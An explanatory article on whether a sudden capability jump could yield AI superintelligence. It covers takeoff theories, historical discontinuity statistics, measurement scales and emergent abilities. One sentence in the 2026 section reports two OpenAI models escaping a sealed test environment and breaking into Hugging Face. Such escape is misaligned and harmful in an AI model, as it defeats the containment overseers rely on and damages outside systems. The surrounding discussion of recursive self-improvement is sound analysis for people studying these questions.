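# Could a sudden jump in AI capability produce superintelligence, and do current systems show signs of it?

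## What superintelligence, human-level ability and a step change mean

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. No one has built it, and researchers, philosophers and company heads disagree about whether anyone can, how soon it might happen, and whether it would develop gradually from current systems or arrive after a sudden jump. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a regular news topic in 2026 because the heads of several AI companies declared that the "singularity", a loosely defined point of runaway technological change, had begun or was close.

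### Human level and above it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a capable human can do. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper that was soon forgotten, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it again in the early 2000s, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Definitions have varied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A group around Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Legg and others at Google DeepMind require a system to match the median adult in each of ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. A system that did most paid work very well but could not recall what it had learned the day before might meet OpenAI's definition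 but not DeepMind's, so people who agree on what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The classic source on superintelligence is the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes the passage in full in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the word its usual modern meaning, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a much stricter standard. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the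 technology of 2010. The early date matters because experts with better tools could build a superintelligence and let it do the work.

Neither term covers narrow superhuman ability, which is performance above the best humans in only one domain. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which could only play the board game Go. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it used no human games, played itself millions of times and within days beat earlier versions that had already defeated the world's best players. Today's general-purpose models are harder to place, since they surpass nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most adults find easy. Genewein and colleagues infer that the first system to qualify as AGI will already be superhuman at many things. A system may therefore reach human level at some tasks years before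 it does at others.

### How developers make current models

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts well how a passage of text continues. This takes far more text than any human could read in a lifetime. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a checking program or another grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. Reasoning models get a lot of this second stage and work through a problem at length before answering, so more computing power at the time of use can improve the answer. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can write code, run it, read the error message and try again. The weights normally stay fixed after training,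 so an agent can keep notes but does not go on learning from its work as an employee does.

Progress comes from more computing power and from better use of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5 and better algorithms add a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". These inputs have grown at a fairly steady rate for a decade, but that does not mean abilities grow steadily too.

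### A step change, an acceleration and growth that is merely fast

A step change, or discontinuity, is a one-off jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose the best AI system's score on some open-ended test has risen by ten points a year for a decade. If a new system gains fifty points at once, and the ten-point years then resume, that is a step change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps in years of earlier progress, which would make this one a five-year jump. If instead the yearly gain rises to thirty points and stays there, progress has accelerated, and people who follow the scores can eventually expect gains of that size. If scores had been rising by fifty points a year all along, another fifty would be fast progress but not a step change. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is largely devoted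 to distinguishing discontinuous progress towards AGI from progress that is fast but continuous, because people often treat them as the same thing.

Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals, makes the confusion worse. The neuroscientist Anil Seth pointed out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. Feeling that we are at a turning point is therefore not evidence that we are, because people would have felt the same at every earlier date.

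Growth can also be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. If capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, the intervals add up to twenty-four months, at which point the curve reaches infinity. Nothing in nature does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect limits of various kinds to bend any such curve into an S shape well before then. Much of the argument about "sudden" superintelligence is about curves like this, which contain no jump but would seem to jump to someone who looked only once a year.

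### A jump to AGI and a rapid rise from it

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's book classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, fast if it lasts minutes to days, and in between if it lasts months or years. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Good made the core argument for this in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will design better machines than people can, and those will design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity" for it in a 1993 essay. He expected it to move faster than any earlier technical revolution and its trigger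 to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

AI does not yet develop its own successors without people, though it does parts of the work. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the field had reached AI that improves "bits of the next AI", which he distinguished from self-improving AI (quoted in Scientific American). By the following May, in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) thought that a system able to develop its own successor might come soon. That August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft was unimpressed by the idea of self-improving AI. He told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and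 that programmers have done so for as long as there have been compilers. The practice is old, as he says, but Good's claim was about what happens once machines can make better machines without human help. Whether improvement then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

All of this starts from an AGI that already exists. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the arrival of AGI from what follows it. "Sudden emergence" is a jump to AGI from a world in which AI systems have been mostly inconsequential. "Explosive aftermath" is a very rapid rise from AGI to superintelligence. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* notes that people who predict a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which they mean.

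Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, explained why this matters in an interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He said older writing on AI risk tended to assume a "brain in a box", in which years of narrow systems with little effect on the world are followed, over a month or perhaps a single day, by one system about as able as a person in most respects. Writers had argued at length about what such a system would do next, but had mostly taken its abrupt arrival for granted. His alternative was a "smooth expansion", in which AI systems take over more tasks each year while individual systems also become more general. On that path, the first system able to do everything a person can do has probably been better than people at most of it for some time, and it exists alongside many other powerful systems. He also mentioned Eric Drexler's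 view that specialised systems may go on doing most of the work, with very general systems never playing a large part.

If AI abilities expand smoothly, and the last human skill a system masters is also the last thing separating it from superintelligence, it could pass from AGI to superintelligence in almost no time. This would not require an intelligence explosion, because nearly all the progress would have come earlier. AGI could also emerge abruptly from some new method and then stay near human level for decades. A leap from well below human level to far above it would require either a sudden emergence of AGI followed soon by explosive growth, or a single gain large enough to skip the human range altogether.

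Events since 2020 have contradicted the original "brain in a box" scenario, because general-purpose models came into wide use before any of them reached AGI. A jump from present models to AGI is still possible, and so is an intelligence explosion afterwards.

### Possible, near, sudden

There are three separate questions about superintelligence: whether it is possible, whether it is near (say, within ten years), and whether it would come suddenly if it came. If it is impossible, it cannot be near, but otherwise no answer settles another. The third question is conditional, so a person can answer it without any view about when superintelligence might come.

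A sudden jump in AI capability may be possible even if current systems show no signs of one, unless such a jump must be preceded by visible signs. In 1993, for example, Vinge thought superintelligence was possible and expected it to arrive abruptly, but he wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, according to EncycloSearch, an online encyclopedia. His view did not require signs of it in the computers of 1993. A sceptic who concludes from missing signs that there will be no jump is assuming that signs would come first, and needs to argue for that assumption. A proponent needs to argue for more than possibility, since a jump that nobody can rule out may still be very unlikely.

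Genewein and colleagues hold another combination of views. They think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near human level, decline to say when AGI will arrive, and suspect that it will affect society through a series of upheavals rather than a single step change. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that some of the wider disagreement is about words. But they find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and they treat the limits of current methods and the speed of takeoff as separate points of dispute.

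### Who said what in 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known statement when he said on a podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A year earlier, Altman had written that "the takeoff has started" in his blog post "The Gentle Singularity" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). As its title suggests, he sees superintelligence as close and the way there as gradual. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, in which the singularity is an unmistakable break. Altman's version is much harder to test, because almost any new ability can count as a sign that the change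 is under way.

According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said at the end of January that the behaviour of bots on a social network for AI agents showed "the very early stages of the singularity". By late July he no longer limited the claim to the "very early stages", arguing that AI is already superhuman at many things. That is true, but a collection of narrow superhuman abilities falls short of superintelligence. In May Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, which even Marcus called safer wording.

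Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the hardest to class as a believer or a sceptic. In March he said AGI had been achieved, but he was answering a podcaster who had defined it as AI able to build a billion-dollar company, and in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. He announced AGI again in September, this time crediting OpenAI's new Astra model (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). In between, he told Washington to ignore "science fiction" about AI (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026) and suggested that people speculate about the singularity to seem clever (TechCentral.ie, *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses*). Huang therefore says that human-level AI is here but treats talk of what might follow as pointless. Both opinions suit a company that sells AI chips, and Marcus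 publicly asked about that incentive. Altman and Musk also have companies to promote.

Marcus replied that nobody making the announcements had defined the word, and he tried several definitions himself. He argued that technological growth has not escaped human control, since people can still switch the machines off, and that humans have not merged with computers. He called the claim "laughable" by Good's standard, because he counts at most two feats that current AI can manage among the ten expert-level ones that he and the researcher Miles Brundage once listed as a test. He does not deny that superintelligence may come, but he thinks it most likely will not come this decade, and he doubts that later generations will single out any one moment.

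Riemer and Peter, who teach at the University of Sydney, object to the question itself. In remarks collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they argue that no single scale measures both humans and machines, so there is no point at which one overtakes the other. This is a real problem for anyone who wants to plot intelligence as a single line, but less of one for superintelligence as Good and Bostrom defined it, since a system that beat people at nearly every task would be ahead whichever scale one picked.

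Bostrom, also in The Week's collection, answered that people living through the singularity may not notice the crossing, just as an astronaut falling into a large black hole passes the point of no return without noticing. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but also one large gap, which is that they lack continual learning. He compares working with them to having a brilliant, superbly educated recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job.

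## How a sudden gain is measured, and how often technologies have shown one

Measuring a jump requires an estimate of where the earlier trend would have led without it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures jumps in any technology in years of progress at the old rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with invented numbers. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and now a new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the device is 95 years early. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large.

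Choosing the old rate takes judgement. The researchers assume that a trend is linear (the same amount each year) or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they lean towards exponential when in doubt. They keep the old trend after one surprising point, but accept a new, faster rate after two in a row. If a century without progress is followed by a century's worth at once, they count no jump, because they subtract the years that passed. One of them then judges whether the earlier data were regular enough for the new point to be a clear break, and they call jumps that pass this check "robust".

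Subtracting the waiting time matters because most records move in steps when viewed over short intervals. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a forecasting model on this pattern and named it Step And Wait. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) describes long-standing records interrupted by concentrated advances, and notes that one has to choose a time resolution before applying the idea. A record broken once a decade moves in visible steps when plotted year by year, but looks smooth over two centuries. AI Impacts counts only the steps that are larger than expected given the wait before them.

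### The historical record

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) drew on about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. The researchers found data for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had one of a century or more. But most of the 88 jumps were in patchy or erratic data, and the researchers judged only 20 robust. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

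| Event | Record | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
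| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

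Some of these jumps had little effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Penicillin, which most people would expect to find on such a list, caused no jump in the syphilis figures. Two of the 38 trends were in AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. The ratings of chess programs rose so evenly that *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calls a point four years ahead of trend "eye-catching". AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier entries, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

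The rarity of large robust jumps depends on the measure used. Grace puts their average rate at 0.1% per trend per year. But they made up 1.4% of new data points and about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, and 32% of the trends had at least one. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, they treat such frequencies as something like an upper bound for technology in general.

When AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps, it concluded that the base rate for all technologies was "extremely low" and that no argument it had seen justified expecting a higher rate for AI. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

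Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not picked them for suddenness, and judged each one mostly from its encyclopedia entry. He found a break in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. He called 12 of the breaks big, or 24% of the list. If a stricter study confirmed a third of those, 8% of technologies would show a large robust break, and his yearly rate would also be about 0.1%. This agreement with the earlier estimate is only weak support, because the one-third is a guess and the classifications are one person's quick judgements.

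*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) cites research on whole fields of technology, in which performance improves exponentially over the long run, and states that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance. This conflicts with AI Impacts' findings less than it seems to, because most of the jumps the group found were in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

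### The same event on different measures

Nuclear weapons, the usual example of a technological leap, were a leap in energy per weight, but the thin price data show no clear advance in energy per dollar. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars and without development costs. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton.

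Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guesses that progress is usually smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. She adds that nuclear weapons may be an exception. They let one plane do the work of a great many, so the cost of an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

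The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took more than a week to carry a message across. For texts longer than about 1,400 words, the ship was still faster. The cable was therefore a 2,085-year jump for short messages but possibly no progress for long ones.

### One jump on two scales

Even when everyone agrees on the measure, the size of a jump depends on the scale. A model's time horizon, for example, is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, and then a new model raises it eightfold, from 3.3 hours to 26.4 hours.

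On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, an eightfold increase is three doublings, or 21 months of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. On a linear scale, where every hour counts equally, the old rate has to be measured in hours per year. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, so over the previous year it grew from about one hour to 3.3 hours, a gain of about 2.3 hours. The new model adds 23.1 hours, or about ten years of progress at that rate. That would roughly reach AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump, while 21 months is far below it.

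The logarithmic scale is the natural choice for judging whether a model is ahead of schedule, because the past trend is close to a straight line on it. The research group Epoch AI takes the logarithm for this reason in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The linear scale also gives strange results. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, even though it was about nine months of progress at the doubling rate in the example.

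But on a trend this fast, the logarithmic scale makes almost any jump look small. A jump from tasks that take a person 3.3 hours to tasks that take a month would count as just over three years of progress. A ten-year jump would need seventeen doublings and would take the horizon to nearly 480,000 hours, or about 240 working years. A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar calculation for a hypothetical secret project that spent a trillion dollars when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing was then growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' thresholds suit ships and bridges, which improved slowly, but a gain in AI could exceed every forecast without reaching them.

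The *Great Eastern* is a real example of a jump that looks smaller when measured against a different trend. The ship was 400 years early compared with a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola would have reached unlimited ship size in the late 1860s, but by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

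The nuclear jump, by contrast, is enormous on either scale, so the choice of scale would not matter for an AI jump that large. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) puts it at about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, measured in doublings, and notes that a linear trend would give a far more extreme figure. With the rounded strengths above, the linear figure would be around three million years.

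### Index points have no fixed size

An hour is at least always the same length. General capability has no such unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit higher scores 73%, and a model two units higher scores 88%. On this curve,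 a rise from 50% to 73% is therefore the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. The curve was chosen because it is simple and because real scores tend to follow an S shape. Other S-shaped curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports that, in the theory of testing, the scale of a hidden trait is arbitrary, since any transformation that keeps the order of the scores gives an equally valid model. Someone could therefore stretch the top of the index until a steady climb became an explosion, and no benchmark result would contradict it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes that many units of measurement rest on consensus. The metre does too, but anyone can check that two metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Nobody knows how to do a similar check with the abilities of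 two models.

Raw benchmark scores are also a poor measure of sudden gains. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves sixty more of them than the last one, its score rises by 20 points, whether it has become much better at mathematics or has picked up one skill that sixty similar problems required.

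Lewis thinks that a different curve would change the details of the ECI but not its broad rise. He worries more about the tests, because their makers design them to tell current models apart. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which seem to separate models more sharply than older benchmarks did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also combines very short tasks with a set of longer ones to measure time horizons. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would appear to speed up on both measures as models moved on to the harder material. In that case, the 2024 speed-up in both indices may come from the same artefact. Lewis says his evidence for this is far from conclusive. Lizka's rough rule for such cases is that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide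 about as much evidence as three independent ones.

Stretching a scale doesn't change which model is ahead or the date on which a model first did something. Lizka therefore recommends tracking milestones, such as whether a model can do a given task yet. A task becoming possible matters on any scale. In an example from AI Impacts, boats may improve gradually, but at some point one of them can reach the next island. Another commenter on Sempere's post would judge suddenness by how the progress affects other people's decisions, and asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the point of view of the Aztecs.

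Reaching a milestone doesn't show that progress jumped, because smooth improvement also reaches each milestone on a particular day. AI Impacts excludes measures that go from zero to something, because every measure that starts at zero does this once. For example, the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters. The group argues that an important first should also produce a jump in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a useful check on claims about AI, but people can apply it only after the event.

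### Whether the base rate applies to AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses AI Impacts' results to argue that large jumps in AI are unlikely. Its reason is that when many people work hard to improve performance in a field, overall progress is made up of progress on many subproblems. A leap on one often barely changes the total, and faster progress on some partly offsets slower progress on others. The paper makes an exception for a large enough change of paradigm, which could bring an entirely new set of subproblems and a different rate of progress. People who expect a sudden jump to AGI often have such a change in mind, so the base rate is least informative about the case they care about. Progress also evens out in this way only if the subproblems advance separately. A language model's skills come largely from the same training, so a better training method could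 improve many of them at once.

It is hard to choose a reference class for AI. AI might resemble telecommunications and particle accelerators, which improved smoothly under sustained effort, or explosives, where a newly discovered physical process replaced an old one. Grace left open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them, which would be the most useful thing to know here. Sempere started from a chance of about 10% that a technology ever shows a large robust break and raised it to 30% for AI, though he said he had not done this in a principled way. Any such adjustment depends on arguments that AI is a special case, which historical frequencies cannot settle.

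A small yearly chance also adds up over many trends. At 0.1% a year, a single trend has about a 1% chance of a large robust jump in a decade. Among a hundred independent trends, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A commenter on Sempere's post argued that AI calls for this kind of count because a jump in any strategically significant ability, such as reasoning or coding, would matter. The 63% figure is too high, since the yearly rate comes from trends selected for their jumps, and AI abilities tend to rise together rather than independently. That correlation also makes a jump in one ability more likely to come with jumps in many others. Even so, a surprise in some AI ability is much more likely than a leap to superintelligence, which would need jumps in nearly all of them.

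The yearly rate may also be too low for AI, because it comes partly from very long histories in which little happened for centuries. If jumps depend more on the amount of progress than on time, the 14% share is the better guide, and a field that moves as fast as AI will have more chances for a jump.

Jumps also seem to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the jump of 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

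## How steady improvement can produce sudden abilities

The argument that AI is an exception depends on how a jump might happen. Most of the proposed mechanisms involve a threshold. Some underlying factor improves at an ordinary pace, and once it passes the threshold, an ability that depends on it appears quickly.

### Long tasks and small errors

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 0.9^50 of such tasks, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step it will finish about 60%. Someone who tests only whole tasks will see a useless system become useful, even though its accuracy on single steps rose by only nine percentage points.

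Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall chance of success s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, a system that is 90% reliable on each step can complete about 7 steps, one that is 99% reliable about 69, and one that is 99.9% reliable about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, but it allows tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the time horizon keeps doubling.

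The formula also limits how sudden the change can be. Suppose the error rate starts at 10% per step and halves every year. Success on the 50-step task then rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over the next four years. That is quick, but people would have a few years of partial success in which to notice it. Longer tasks become achievable later, but no more abruptly. Once the error rate is down to 0.1%, success on a 5,000-step task rises through almost the same percentages over the following four years. An ability could arrive with a single new model only if that model cut the error rate several-fold, which would itself be a sudden jump.

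A system could get such a drop in its error rate by learning to check its own work, because the formula assumes that mistakes stay uncorrected. If a system that errs on 10% of steps starts to fix nine out of ten mistakes, only 1% of steps still contain one, and its success rate on the 50-step task jumps from 0.5% to 60%.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that every step carries the same independent risk of error. Sinha and colleagues tested it by giving models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy at each step, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy fell partly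 because the transcript got longer and partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the transcript, later answers got worse.

Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models did not. Reasoning models could also complete far more steps in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100, and GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, completed over 2,100.

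*LEAD* (2026) similarly argues that greater size makes models more accurate on single steps but doesn't by itself prevent errors from compounding. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption of independent errors a useful null model but says nobody has confirmed it as a law. Long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and researchers can't yet predict what will cause a derailment. If that is right, progress on long tasks depends on removing particular causes of failure and could be more uneven than the formula implies. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces and having agents handle one at a time. This requires knowing the pieces in advance, which is realistic for some puzzles but much less so for research.

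### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made abilities that seem to appear suddenly a research topic. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, scores stay near chance while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise well above it. GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters (the model's weights).

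An instructive example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective was at fault and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later kept the same basic design and beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters, which showed that the earlier failure reflected a threshold in scale rather than a limit of the method.

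Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Their explanation uses the same compounding formula. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens earns credit only when every token is right, the success rate is about p^L. If p rises smoothly with model size, p^L stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply.

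They checked this in several ways. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by the number of wrong digits, the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, the small models scored above chance, but by too little for the earlier tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two harsh metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option as the most likely. The researchers also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

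Other work supports them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump if researchers have only five models across many orders of magnitude. With more models, abilities that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent follow smooth S-shaped curves. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), the scores of 19 models on multi-step problems stay near zero up to a certain amount of training compute and then surge. But a regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance at every intermediate step, and failed only for the final answer.

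Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and they found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would rise sharply, and they noted that some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

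A more basic reply is that harsh metrics are often the ones people care about. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) notes that in many practical and policy settings, the measure of interest may be discontinuous. For example, a bank can't use a sum with only four of its five digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the change inside a model can be gradual, which helps with forecasting, but the model's usefulness can still change abruptly.

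Some changes inside models are abrupt as well. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point, but at many sizes they fell into two groups: some learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training, and others failed. The two groups remained even when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring did not create them. The chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with size. Developers usually train one model per size, and a graph of such models can show a leap only because a lucky run followed an unlucky one.

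*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar within single training runs. The researchers studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at a different time in each run, though earlier on average in larger models. It appeared as the model learned certain attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers took a model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after, most of the ability appeared at once.

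These models are tiny and their skills are narrow, and at the larger sizes every run learned to continue the sequence. A leading model presumably learns many such skills, and if it learns them at unrelated times, its overall performance will seem to improve smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, though it adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. The evidence on emergent abilities would bear on a leap to superintelligence only if many skills shared a component that a model could acquire all at once.

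### Chimpanzees and humans

The main reason to think such a component exists is that evolution seems to have produced one. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended sudden takeoff for many years, including in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses that debate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on If Anyone Builds It, their book's companion website. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet people have been to the moon, while chimpanzees have almost no technology.

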